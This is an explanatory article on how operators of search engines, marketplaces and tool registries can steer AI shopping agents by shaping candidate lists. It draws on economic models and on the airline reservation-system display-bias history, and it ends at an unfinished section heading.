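# How control of discovery layers can steer AI agents, and how to audit it

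## What is a discovery layer, and where does it stand between an AI agent and its options?

A discovery layer is a service that finds, filters and orders the options from which a person or program chooses. Search engines, online marketplaces and app stores do this for people. An AI agent is a language model that takes steps on a user's behalf, such as searching, opening pages, calling software tools and buying. It cannot look at every shop or web page, so it sends a request to a discovery layer and works with the short list it gets back, called its candidate set. The organisation that runs the discovery layer, called the intermediary, can change what the agent does by changing this list, without altering the agent itself.

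This already happens on a large scale. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own count in November 2026, ChatGPT was handling about a fifth as many searches as Google. That figure excludes requests that ChatGPT answers without searching the web.

Suppose a baker asks an agent to find a supplier for 5,000 recycled-cardboard cake boxes, delivered within two weeks. Ten suppliers could fill the order with boxes of equal quality. Their prices, including delivery, rise in steps of $50 from $1,000 at Supplier 1 to $1,450 at Supplier 10. The discovery layer returns four of the ten. The baker would want Supplier 1, but asked the agent because nobody at the bakery knows that Supplier 1 exists.

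### Where the agent can look

The agent will probably start with a web search. Companies such as Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl sell search services that return titles, URLs and short extracts to a program, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude each use a search engine specific to their platform. Agents reach most pages this way, according to *AX is the New AEO* (2026), so search ranking still determines much of what they see.

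A marketplace is narrower. It hosts sellers' offers and usually earns a commission on each sale. But it has become harder to say where a marketplace ends. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's Shop Direct programme now includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants.

If some box suppliers offer software tools that quote prices, the agent might look for them in a tool registry, a directory of tools, services or other agents that it can call. Many of these registries list tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources and tools. Registries differ in who controls them. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five, including the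 central MCP Registry, a Microsoft directory that a company manages for its own agents, and a scheme in which each agent publishes a description of itself at a standard web address.

Shopping protocols are the most recent development. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises how an agent opens, updates and completes a checkout with a merchant. The Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google developed with industry partners, covers more of the purchase, from searching a merchant's catalogue through the cart and checkout to managing the order. A protocol is a shared format for messages, and the discovery layer is the service that uses it. The format does not determine which merchant should get the sale. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) notes that the Agentic Commerce Protocol also does not specify whether the product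 offered matches the one delivered.

### Five stages between the request and the order

In any of these places, the outcome of the baker's request depends on which suppliers are eligible, which of them the layer retrieves, how it orders them, how it describes them, and whether the agent can reach and pay the one it chooses.

Eligibility is decided before the agent makes a request. A supplier that is missing from a search engine's index, or excluded by a marketplace's terms for sellers, cannot appear for any query. The intermediary sets the admission rules, and can also charge for entry or crawl some sites more thoroughly than others. Admission rules vary widely. According to OpenAI's *Get Started* page for merchants, only approved partners can submit product feeds to ChatGPT, and OpenAI may remove a product or ban a seller that breaks its content rules. By contrast, the MCP Registry's *Moderation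 Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. Exclusion at this stage is hard to notice because the agent gets no sign that anything is missing.

Retrieval is the layer's selection for one request. *AI Tool Discovery at Scale* (2026) formalizes this for tools. Given a set $\mathcal{T}$ of $N$ tools, the system answers a query $q$ with a ranked list $\mathcal{D}_K(q) \subseteq \mathcal{T}$ of size $K$. In the baker's case, $N = 10$ and $K = 4$. The intermediary chooses $K$, the method that matches queries to listings, and any filters for region or freshness.

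In practice $K$ is small. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 people and found that the search engine behind ChatGPT returned about 14 results per query, those behind Claude and Grok about 9, and DeepSeek's about 5. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. Some of the gap may be due to the donors asking different things, but the researchers also saw clear differences in favoured sites when they gave the companies' models the same 1,000 prompts. These differences need not be the result of steering, since a site that refuses a crawler would produce the same pattern.

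The layer then ranks the options it has selected, using a formula that can weigh price, relevance, past sales or the intermediary's own revenue. The order matters partly because agents open few pages. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave one fixed agent 100 hard questions and ran it on three search services in turn. Per question, the agent made 2.3 to 2.7 searches, each returning up to ten results, and tried to open only 1.0 to 1.3 pages. It passed over nearly all the other results based on their titles, extracts and positions in the list. Even designs that restrict the intermediary tend to let it control the ranking. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, a discovery service may not alter a publisher's record or use its ranking to override a revocation, but it may still optimise the ranking.

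Description covers the title, extract, price, rating, badge or "sponsored" label that comes with each option. A seller often writes the raw material. In the product feeds that OpenAI's *Feed Reference* specifies, the merchant supplies the title, description, price and, optionally, an average star rating. The intermediary decides how much of this to pass on and what to add. In Selvam and Ghosh's test, Brave returned a median of 7,810 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) of search results per question, compared with 2,704 for Firecrawl. Brave's results contained enough to answer 30 of the 100 questions before the agent opened a page, compared with 16 for each of the other two services. The agent's final scores were still almost the same, at 25, 25 and 26 correct, although a sample of 100 questions is too small to rule out a gap of several points.

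Labels are a particular weakness because an agent often receives them as plain text or not at all, and it is unlikely to discount a paid listing that looks like every other result. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP endpoints, the addresses at which agents call tools, and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of them. Of the 6,499 advertisements it collected, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label.

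In the last stage, access, the agent has to read the supplier's page and then place an order, and either step can fail. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI search services handle pages and found that none of them read content that appears only after a browser runs the page's JavaScript. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, also reused stored copies, so an answer could reflect a version of the page from half an hour to a day or more earlier. If Supplier 1 cut its price this morning, the agent may still be comparing yesterday's price. Some sites also block agents outright. The intermediary can also offer its own checkout to only some sellers. According to Guo and colleagues, only tens of millions of the products in Amazon's Shop Direct are eligible for Buy for Me, the feature that completes a purchase on an outside merchant's site.

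The stages also affect one another. In November 2025, the marketing agency PMG (2025) reported an OpenAI announcement that a merchant's use of ChatGPT's Instant Checkout would be a "considered factor" in ranking merchants that sell the same item. Access to payment would then influence ranking. This rule might serve the shopper, who can pay at once, or OpenAI, which collected a fee on those purchases. It might well serve both, so knowing the rule isn't enough to determine whether the shopper has lost out.

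### What counts as steering

Steering means shaping the candidate set, its order or its labels so that choices serve the intermediary rather than the user. Steering towards products or services that the intermediary owns is called self-preferencing. According to the think tank Bruegel, the EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids the large platforms it covers from favouring their own offers in crawling and indexing as well as ranking.

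Every discovery layer shapes what it returns, however, so the definition needs a point of comparison. A workable one is the set of options that an independent adviser with the same information would show. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) similarly set an "independent-advice benchmark" against fifteen other objectives that a platform might pursue. The information must be the same because an intermediary that ranks Supplier 1 too low, having not yet learned of its price cut, has made a mistake that an honest adviser would also have made. The adviser should also face the same limit on space. For the baker, the adviser's list is Suppliers 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order, with delivered prices.

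The unfiltered list is a poor benchmark for steering in a large market, even though nobody has tampered with it. It still has to come in some order, and alphabetical order favors firms whose names begin with A. It also includes spam and dead links. And agents choose less accurately from long lists. In *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari, 2026), a model that read an entire registry picked the right entry for a task 85% of the time with 10 entries and 12% of the time with 7,278. A system that first retrieved a shortlist and then ranked it went from 81% to 39% over the same range. The raw list would therefore work for ten box suppliers, but in a market of thousands, the filter is most of what makes the service useful. A benchmark that counts all filtering as steering would wrongly treat this benefit as harm.

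The adviser benchmark has two weaknesses. If the boxes differed in quality as well as price, two honest advisers could disagree, so in realistic cases the benchmark gives a range of acceptable lists. Ranking each product correctly may also not be enough. In a theoretical model by Guo and colleagues, an assistant always shows a shopper the two products that suit them best. Some shoppers still end up worse off than with no assistant, because the second product makes the price of the first more noticeable and they switch to something of lower quality. The adviser therefore also has to consider which products it shows together.

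Measured against the adviser's list, the baker can lose Supplier 1 at every stage:

| Stage | What goes wrong | List the agent receives | Agent buys from | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Supplier 1 is not in the index | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Supplier 2 | $50 |
| Retrieval | A filter drops Suppliers 1 and 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Supplier 3 | $100 |
| Order | Supplier 1 comes last, and the agent opens only the top two pages | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Supplier 3 | $100 |
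| Description | The extracts omit prices, and Supplier 4 has a "top choice" badge | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Supplier 4 | $150 |
| Access | Checkout works only for Suppliers 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Supplier 3 | $100 |

In the description and access rows, the agent receives exactly the adviser's four suppliers in the adviser's order, so anyone who checked only the list and its ranking would find nothing wrong.

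### Steering, tuned listings and the agent's own preferences

A baker who ends up with Supplier 4 has paid $150 too much and cannot tell why from the receipt. The intermediary may have steered the agent, Supplier 4 may have written its listing to appeal to AI systems, or the agent may have a bias that no one in the market introduced.

Sellers do try to influence what agents find. *AX is the New AEO* describes current advice to businesses to scatter mentions of themselves across forum threads, listicles and other sites where an AI system is likely to find them. It is less clear how well this works. The same paper cites a 2025 benchmark in which most page rewrites with the same aim left the page's ranking unchanged or lowered it. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) simulates many providers rewriting the profiles that a user's agent reads. As they adapted together,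 providers gained exposure and the quality of the agent's selections fell, even though the platform did no steering. The paper's remedy was a platform policy that used records of how well providers had delivered to decide who got later opportunities, and it raised quality above the level before anyone adapted. So an intermediary that intervenes in the ranking can benefit the user, which is another reason not to equate intervention with steering.

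The agent also affects which options it ends up with. Amani and colleagues found that the pages chatbots cited tended to come from more popular sites than the search results as a whole. An agent that does the same might pass over a small box-maker wherever the layer placed it. The agent also writes the search query. In the same data, nearly 80% of users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the resulting queries had fewer than 10 to 15. If the agent leaves "inside two weeks" out of the query, the layer will return slow suppliers even if it is working properly.

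These causes often work together. An intermediary that moves Supplier 4 to the top gains little if the agent reads all four listings with equal care, so steering by order depends on a weakness in the agent. The causes are even harder to separate when one company supplies both the agent's model and the discovery layer. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also sets the rules for the product feeds those models search, so a bias towards certain merchants could come from the models or the rules.

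## Why would an intermediary show anything but the best options?

An intermediary usually earns more from some choices than from others. In June 2022, Amazon's Canadian marketplace charged sellers commissions of 6% to 45%, depending on the product type (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, *Monetizing Steering*, 2023). An intermediary loses money by showing the user's best option first when another option pays more. Its main reason to do so anyway is that a badly served user might go elsewhere.

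### Two options and two commissions

Suppose option A is worth $10 to a user, after its price, and pays the intermediary $1. Option B is worth $8 and pays $3. Steering the user to B earns the intermediary an extra $2 today. If a user who leaves costs it $20 in future income, and steering raises the chance of leaving by $\Delta$, then steering pays as long as

$$3 - 1 > 20\Delta, \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta < 0.10.$$

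So the intermediary profits from steering unless it raises the chance of leaving by 10 percentage points or more.

Few people leave over a purchase that seemed fine, so $\Delta$ depends on whether users notice the steering and on how easily they can switch once they do. If users leave only after noticing, $\Delta$ is the product of those two chances:

| User | Notices | Leaves after noticing | Rise in chance of leaving | Net gain from steering |
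|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely compares, has few alternatives | 10% | 20% | 2 points | $1.60 |
| Rarely compares, switches easily | 10% | 60% | 6 points | $0.80 |
| Often compares, has few alternatives | 50% | 20% | 10 points | $0 |
| Often compares, switches easily | 50% | 60% | 30 points | −$4.00 |

An intermediary that steers loses money only on the last of these users. Making it easy to switch does little for users who never find out they were steered. A fine can help deter steering that users don't notice. If an auditor has a 1% chance of catching each steered sale and the fine is $100, the intermediary expects to lose another $1 per steered sale, and the limit on $\Delta$ falls from 10 points to 5.

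In this example, steering only moves $2 from the user to the intermediary. Steering can also cost the user more than the intermediary gains. If B paid $2 instead of $3, the intermediary would gain $1 from a choice that cost the user $2, and it would still steer whenever $\Delta$ was below 5 points. Steering doesn't require a rival product either. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) studies a monopolist that advises each consumer whether to buy its one product, and gives conditions under which the monopolist recommends purchases that reduce total welfare.

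The example holds the commissions and the $20 fixed. In a real market, sellers set their prices and commissions with the ranking in mind, and users decide whether to use the intermediary at all.

### Sending users to the wrong store first

Supermarkets put milk and bread at the back so that shoppers walk past other products. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) opens with examples like this and explains them using a model with one intermediary and two stores. Each user values one store at $u^H$ and the other at a lower $u^L$, and loses $c$ in time or effort on every visit. Only the intermediary can tell the stores apart before a user's first visit. It announces the probability $q$ with which it will send a user to the preferred store first. Users it sends to the less-preferred store shop there and may then visit the preferred one.

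A user for whom the second store alone is not worth a visit will use the service only if

$$c \le \frac{u^H + (1-q)\,u^L}{2-q},$$

where the right-hand side is the average value of a visit. It falls as $q$ falls. Diverting users therefore drives away those with the highest visit costs, and earns extra visits from those who stay.

A simple example shows how diverting users can raise an intermediary's income. Each user's preferred store is worth $10 to them and pays the intermediary $1 a visit, while the other store is worth $2 and pays $3. Users' costs per visit are spread evenly from $0 to $10. If the intermediary directs everyone to their preferred store first, all users come, and it earns an average of $1.60 per potential user. If it sends half of them to the wrong store first, 27% stay away, but its income rises to $2.13. If the payments are swapped, so that the preferred store pays $3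 and the other pays $1, the same diversion cuts income from $3.20 to $2.67. The incentive to divert therefore depends on whether the intermediary is paid more for visits to the stores users prefer or for visits to the others.

The model assumes that users can observe $q$. Hagiu and Jullien point out that if users could not, no $q$ above one half would last. An intermediary with a reputation for good directions could earn more by secretly giving worse ones, and users would expect it to. An honest intermediary would then gain from having its directions checked, because users would otherwise have no reason to trust them.

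Diversion can also push stores to lower their prices. A store that receives only its keenest customers can charge them a high price. If the intermediary also sends visitors who care less for the store, the store has to lower its price to sell to them, and the lower price attracts more users to the intermediary. The intermediary has another motive when every store pays the same fee. The fee has to be low enough for the least popular store to stay, so sending that store more visitors lets the intermediary raise the fee for every store.

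In a later paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien find that platforms that charge users for access have weaker incentives to divert search than platforms that don't. In their original model, access fees reduce diversion but generally do not end it.

### Selling the first place

Sellers can also compete for a good position, and the effect on users depends on how they compete. *Paying for prominence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2011) compares several routes. A salesman paid by commission promotes the product that pays him the most. A higher price leaves more room for commission, so that product tends to be more expensive, and customers who know little about the market end up buying it. On a price comparison site, users look at the cheapest product first, so sellers win the top place by cutting their prices.

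Commissions have some advantages. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* describes work by Inderst and Ottaviani in which commissions encourage brokers to sell products that are cheaper to supply, because firms with lower costs can afford to pay brokers more. Commissions can also reduce the fee the broker charges the buyer. When brokers had to disclose their commissions, the commissions on all products fell.

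Bar-Isaac and Shelegia ask whether a marketplace does better by auctioning the top place or by awarding it with an algorithm. In their basic model, two identical sellers offer the same product, and users see only the seller in the top place. The marketplace takes a share $f$ of each sale. A seller that charges $p$ for a product that costs $c$ to supply keeps $p(1-f)-c$ per sale, so it prices as if its cost were $c/(1-f)$.

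Say the product costs $20 to supply and $100-p$ people buy it at price $p$. Open competition would bring the price down to $20. A monopolist would charge $60, sell 40 units and make $1,600. The marketplace can collect that whole amount in either of two ways:

- It auctions the top place and takes no commission. The winner has no visible rival and charges $60. Both sellers know that winning is worth $1,600, so they bid up to that sum.
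- It gives the top place to the cheaper seller and takes two-thirds of each sale. A seller that keeps a third of its price needs $60 to cover a cost of $20, and competition drives the price down to exactly that. The marketplace's share is $40 on each of 40 sales.

Users pay $60 in both cases. With the algorithm, however, an auditor would find the cheapest offer at the top of every list, where an independent adviser would also put it. The harm comes from the fee, so it would not count as steering under the adviser benchmark, and no test of the ranking would find it.

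The two methods are no longer equivalent when the marketplace must charge the same commission in many different markets. An auction works best with zero commission in every market, so the commission needs no adjusting. An algorithm has the advantage where a seller has market power, because the marketplace can refuse to show that seller until the seller lowers its price. In an earlier draft, Bar Isaac and Shelegia (2022) note that consumers may prefer the algorithm in that case too.

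### When the intermediary owns a seller

Ownership gives the intermediary the seller's whole profit instead of a commission. In *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) let the intermediary own seller 1, which competes with an independent seller 2. Users differ in taste, and a share $\mu$ of them rely on the intermediary's advice. It knows which seller suits each of them, but it also sends its own seller a share $b$ who would have been slightly better off with the rival. Seller 1's share of the market is then

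$$D_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{u_1-u_2}{2t} + \mu b,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the value that each seller offers and $t$ is how much users mind a poor fit.

The effect on users depends on how a seller responds to having customers it can count on. If sellers compete on price, seller 1 raises its price. Suppose $t = \$20$, there are no production costs, and all users rely on the advice. Without bias, each seller charges $20 and serves half the market. If the intermediary misdirects 15% of users, the model's formulas give a price of $22 for its own seller, seller 1, which now serves 55% of the market, and $18 for the rival. Users are worse off because more of them get a poor match and the seller they are sent to charges more. Seller 1's profit per potential user rises by $2.10 and the rival's falls by $1.90, so the most the rival would pay the intermediary to stop is less than seller 1 gains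 from the bias.

The result can reverse if sellers compete on quality. A free, ad-funded website pays for better content once, however many people read it, so it has more reason to improve when it can count on more readers. Bias then makes the intermediary's own site better and the rival's worse. Users can gain overall if quality is cheap to improve and the two sites are such close substitutes that a poor match does them little harm. De Cornière and Taylor call the price case "conflict" and the quality case "congruence". A duty to give objective advice always helps users under conflict but can hurt them under congruence. Requiring the intermediary to recommend both sellers equally fails in both cases, because a seller guaranteed half of the recommendations can't win more by improving its offer.

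This is the best economic argument for integration, but it applies only in some markets. It does not apply to the baker in the earlier example, who is buying boxes of equal quality and cares about price, because that is a case of conflict. The argument also holds only if the extra profit goes into the product.

The intermediary's own product may also be the best one. In *Prominence and consumer search*, Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou model a market in which everyone looks at one prominent firm first. When products differ in quality, the best firm gains the most from being prominent, and making it prominent raises both industry profit and consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. In such a market, banning an intermediary from ranking its own product first would hurt users whenever that product was the best.

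In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if there are no consistent quality differences, making one firm prominent typically raises industry profit and lowers consumer surplus, even though the prominent firm charges less than its rivals. In de Cornière and Taylor's price example, the favoured seller charges more. Armstrong and colleagues assume users can look at the first firm and move on, while de Cornière and Taylor assume uninformed users go where the intermediary sends them. An agent that buys the first adequate result is closer to these uninformed users.

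A ranking also has to use some criterion. Random ordering would favour no one, but the best product would then usually not be at the top, where it helps users most. Ranking by price alone would favour cheap, poor products. Any formula that weighs price against quality or delivery time helps some sellers more than others, sometimes including the intermediary's own.

### Motives other than ownership

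Franck and Peitz use the term "recommendation power" for a platform's ability to steer users while controlling the visibility that sellers depend on. It combines information power, which comes from selecting and ordering what users see, with intermediation power, which comes from standing between sellers and the customers they need to reach. A search service that box suppliers could easily do without might have a lot of information power but little intermediation power.

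Their fifteen objectives other than independent advice fall into three groups:

| Aim | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate income or data | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more from users; sponsored recommendations; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; making others depend on the platform's ecosystem; preserving its role as gateway |
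| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety |

Selling the platform's own offers is only one of the fifteen items, so an intermediary that owns nothing it lists can still have many reasons to depart from independent advice. Commissions are the motive in the example of A and B. Advertising works like the poorly signposted store in Hagiu and Jullien's model, because the intermediary earns money from what users see on the way to what they want. An intermediary might also want data, and show an option it expects the user to reject to learn from the reaction. This makes its advice slightly worse now but could improve it later.

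Some of these objectives are harmless or useful. Hagiu and Jullien report that Netflix's system recommended another film when the one that best matched a customer's taste was out of stock. An intermediary that demotes fraudulent sellers for safety also departs from a neutral list, but in a way most users would want.

An intermediary can bring prices down by threatening to rank expensive offers lower. It can also use the threat of a lower ranking to push sellers into using its own payment service or advertising, and then much of the benefit goes to the intermediary. Franck and Peitz observe that users and sellers often cannot tell whether a high position reflects relevance, payment or ownership. Even someone who could see that the ranking had changed would still have to work out why.

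### Cheap comparison and hidden lists

If agents can compare options at almost no cost, the incentive to steer might disappear. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, users whose visit costs are below the value of the less preferred store visit both stores whatever the order, so diverting them earns nothing. An agent that opened every page for a fraction of a cent would behave the same way.

Other models are less encouraging. In *Can Prominence Matter even in an Almost Frictionless Market?*, Rhodes (2011) finds that it can. His consumers know what each product is worth to them but not which retailer sells it, and the prominent retailer earns significantly more than the others even when the costs of searching and comparing are essentially zero. In Armstrong and Zhou's model of a price comparison site, prices are lower when search costs are higher, because the first place is then more valuable and sellers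 cut their prices further to win it. Agents that search with little effort could weaken that competition. Easy comparison also helps only if the agent compares, and in Selvam and Ghosh's test of three search services, the agent tried to open little more than one page per question.

Delegation also makes steering harder to notice. A baker who looks at four suppliers might see that the third is cheaper than the first, but not if they get only an order confirmation. If the chance of noticing falls to 2%, steering raises the chance of leaving by only 2 points, even if every user who notices leaves at once. Steering to option B then still earns the intermediary $1.60, and only an agent that checks the list on the user's behalf can restrain it.

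How well the threat of switching works depends on who would switch. The agent's developer often chooses the search service, so a service that loses a developer loses all of that developer's users at once, which should make it more careful. But the service can also pay the developer to stay. De Cornière and Taylor cite press reports that Google paid $300 million to remain the default search engine in Firefox. A similar deal for an agent would compensate the developer but not the user, who would get worse results. And if one company runs both the agent and the discovery layer, nobody may be able to switch.

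Guo and colleagues model what happens to a platform's income when AI compares products for shoppers. The platform hosts two of three products, which are of high, middle and low quality, and earns commission only on the two it hosts. Without AI, shoppers see only the hosted products and give too much weight to whichever of price or quality stands out. With AI, all three products are available. Under "assistance", the AI shows each shopper the two products that suit them best. Under "delegation", it picks one, which the shopper can accept or refuse.

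Where the model allows a comparison, the platform earns at least as much from delegation as from assistance. Shoppers who compare products themselves give price too much weight, which keeps prices down. An agent gives quality its full weight, so sellers of better products can charge more. A platform therefore has a reason to promote delegation even if its ranking is unbiased, although shoppers also see the least of the list when they delegate.

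Delegation can still leave the platform worse off than having no AI. Without AI, the platform does best by hosting the high- and low-quality products, which are too different to compete hard on price. An agent also considers the middle-quality product, a closer rival that can force down the top product's price. For example, the three qualities could be 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, with shoppers' willingness to pay for a unit of quality spread evenly from 0 to 2. If unaided shoppers give quality 80% of its proper weight, the model's formulas put the top product's price at 1.68 without AI and 1.15 with an agent. The platform's revenue from hosted sales falls by 19%, from 0.93 per shopper to 0.75, even if it switches to hosting the two better products. If unaided shoppers give quality only 50% of its proper weight, prices are already low without AI, and the agent raises that revenue from 0.58 to 0.75.

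The AI in this model always ranks products by their true value to the shopper, so the platform cannot recover a loss by steering. A real platform that lost a fifth of its hosted revenue in this way would have an obvious motive to demote close rivals of its most profitable products or hide those rivals from the agent.

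## How strongly does the order of a list steer people?

Airlines once had a similar motive and the means to act on it. In the mid-1970s, American Airlines and United Airlines began installing terminals in travel agencies, which used them to look up and book flights. American's system, Sabre, and United's system, Apollo, each listed rivals' flights alongside its owner's, because no airline flew everywhere and few agencies had more than one system. Travel agents therefore chose flights for their clients from a list that one of the sellers had arranged. This makes the reservation systems the closest precedent for a discovery layer that serves AI agents.

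An airline industry committee was working on a shared, neutral reservation system, but the effort failed when United and American pulled out to build their own, according to *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990). The paper came out of an antitrust suit that Continental Airlines brought against the two.

### How Sabre and Apollo ordered flights

By the mid-1980s, travel agencies using Sabre took in 43% of US travel agency revenue, and those using Apollo took in 27%, according to the Seventh Circuit's ruling in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985). The ruling also explains one way to bias a list. Suppose a client wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at noon, and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. If Apollo adds a 30-minute penalty to flights by United's rivals when it sorts the list, it treats Frontier's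 flight as a 12:30 departure and lists United's first.

The screen still showed the true departure times, so an alert travel agent would not be fooled, but many clients didn't mind leaving 25 minutes later. Each screen also had room for only eight flights, so a penalty could push a rival's flight onto the next screen, which appeared only if the travel agent pressed a button. American's own 1982 study found that travel agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time, and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time.

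Rivals alleged that the owners went well beyond small penalties. New York Air began competing with American on flights from La Guardia to Detroit in late 1981, and its flights soon dropped to the bottom of Sabre's screen. Its bookings dwindled, and it ended all eight of its daily Detroit flights. Continental complained that Sabre withheld its discount fares on 49 routes where Continental competed with American.

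Robert Crandall, American's president, openly defended the bias to Congress in 1983, saying that the preferential display of American's flights, and the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place". On this view, favourable placement was American's return on its investment in Sabre. The argument is weak because much of the harm fell on others. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, found that neither travel agencies nor their customers could prevent the bias or offset its effect, and the other airlines couldn't stop it either.

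Nobody established how much the bias was worth. According to Edelman's *Distribution at American Airlines (A)* (2009), American reported that its first 200 installations in travel agencies brought in an extra $20.1 million a year in passenger revenue. A 1983 analysis for United put the gain from having Apollo in an agency, instead of another airline's system, at 13% of revenue. United later argued that only about half of this should count, because the rest was business it would otherwise have lost to the rival system's owner. *Airline Competition* (1986), by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any estimate.

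These figures also include effects other than order. The Department of Transportation (1988) examined a "halo effect", the extra revenue an airline earns from its relationship with the agencies that use its system. A travel agent who dealt with American's staff every week might have booked more American flights even if the screen had been neutral.

### What the 1984 rules changed

The Board's rules took effect in November 1984. They barred systems owned by airlines from using an airline's identity to select or rank flights, and required those systems to consider a minimum number of connecting airports when building a list. They also banned discriminatory booking fees. The rules still allowed systems to bias their lists against certain foreign airlines. United challenged the rules in the Seventh Circuit and lost.

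United and American responded to the fee rule by setting uniform fees. These were much higher overall, although some airlines paid less than before. An intermediary that can't earn money from its ranking may still earn it from fees, as in Bar-Isaac and Shelegia's model of a marketplace.

Some bias survived the rules. They covered only a system's main display, so some owners offered a biased secondary display as well, until the government negotiated an end to the practice and then banned it in 1992. A subtler method was to choose a criterion that did not mention any airline but happened to suit the owner. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) describes two examples from Apollo:

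- Apollo ranked connections on a single airline above connections that involved a change of airline. At Denver, where United had its hub, a commuter airline flew turboprops under United's code, so its connections with United counted as a single airline. Frontier flew jets on competing routes, but a passenger connecting from Frontier to United changed airlines, and Apollo listed that trip lower.
- Apollo gave heavy weight to how close a flight's departure was to the requested time. This often put trips with a change of plane above more convenient one-stop flights on a single plane. It helped Apollo's owners United and US Airways, which ran hubs, and hurt airlines such as Alaska that did not.

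Both criteria had a plausible defence, since travellers generally prefer to stay with one airline and to leave at the time they asked for. American was less convincing when it asked the regulator to limit how much other systems used a third criterion, total journey time, because internal documents showed that this criterion tended to place American's flights lower in the list.

Owners could also change the data that went into the ranking formula rather than the formula itself. Delta complained in 1986 that American moved its own flights up the list by giving Sabre flight times shorter than the real ones. A neutral list also did not guarantee equal access. A later GAO report noted that differences in how the systems connected to airlines' internal records might make the host airline easier and more reliable to book than others, although the two largest systems said the effect on bookings was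 minimal.

In 1997, the Department of Transportation responded with two narrow rules. One required every system to offer at least one list that didn't favor single-airline connections. The other banned any list that both ignored total journey time when selecting flights and gave single-plane flights no preference over connections. The department put off a broader rule requiring every ranking to be rationally related to what consumers wanted. Several years earlier, it had doubted that there was a single best way to display flights, and the same doubt applies to the independent-adviser benchmark.

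The rules gave travel agencies the right to protect themselves by re-sorting the lists with outside software. The Department of Transportation found that relatively few did, so the right made little difference.

By 2002, American had sold Sabre and United had sold Apollo, and travellers were starting to book online. The Transportation Department let most of the rules lapse at the end of January 2004 and kept the ban on display bias for only six more months. The Justice Department had told it that the rules against bias appeared to have achieved their goals.

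Separate ownership did not end the disputes. In January 2011, Sabre, by then independent, told travel agencies that it was biasing its displays against American, which was trying to get agencies to book with it directly. A court ordered Sabre to stop, and the government warned distributors about display bias. According to Business Travel News, American's lawyer later argued in court that the bias had continued after the order and the warning. Skift (2021) reported that American, which had built Sabre to favour its own flights, was suing it again, alleging that a new display favoured Delta by omitting, hiding or misrepresenting some of American's products.

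Europe adopted its own code of conduct for reservation systems in 1989 and kept a duty of neutral display when it revised the code in 2009. Neutral ordering protects a client only if the person reading the list also chooses fairly. In a review before the 2009 revision, the European Commission described travel agents as the missing link in the code, according to European Sources Online's *Travel reservations review put on fast track*. The Commission suggested giving passengers their own screen in the agency, or at least a printout, so that they could see the options the travel agent was choosing from.

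### Separating position from quality

American's figure for the first line does not isolate the position effect, which is how much an option's place in the list alone changes its chance of being chosen. The first flight was often the best one for the client, so travel agents would have booked many of those flights from any line. Click data from any useful ranking has the same problem, because the ranking puts good options near the top.

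The standard model of clicks separates the two causes. It treats the chance of a click as the chance that a user examines a position, times the chance that the option appeals to a user who has examined it:

$$P(\text{click on option } i \text{ in position } k) = e_k \times a_i.$$

In this example, buyers of cake boxes see only Suppliers 1 and 4. Everyone examines the first position and 60% examine the second, so $e_1 = 1$ and $e_2 = 0.6$. Supplier 1 appeals to 50% of the buyers who examine it, and Supplier 4, which charges more, appeals to 20%.

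| | Supplier 1 listed first | Supplier 4 listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on Supplier 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Clicks on Supplier 4 | 12% | 20% |

An honest intermediary always lists Supplier 1 first, so its records contain only the left-hand column. The second position's true figure is 60% as many clicks as the first, but these records show 24%, which makes it look as though hardly anyone reads that far. If the intermediary puts the suppliers in random order, each position holds options of the same average quality. The first position then averages 35% and the second 21%, which gives the right ratio.

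The model assumes that position affects only whether people look at an option. But people may also think better of an option because it is at the top, particularly on a site that labels its default order "Recommended". Or they may stop at the first option if it is good enough, so that their chance of seeing the second depends on what the first one is. Data on what people do after a click can help to test whether position changes their opinion. If a high position makes a hotel seem better, people who open its page should also be more likely to book it.

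### Hotels in random order

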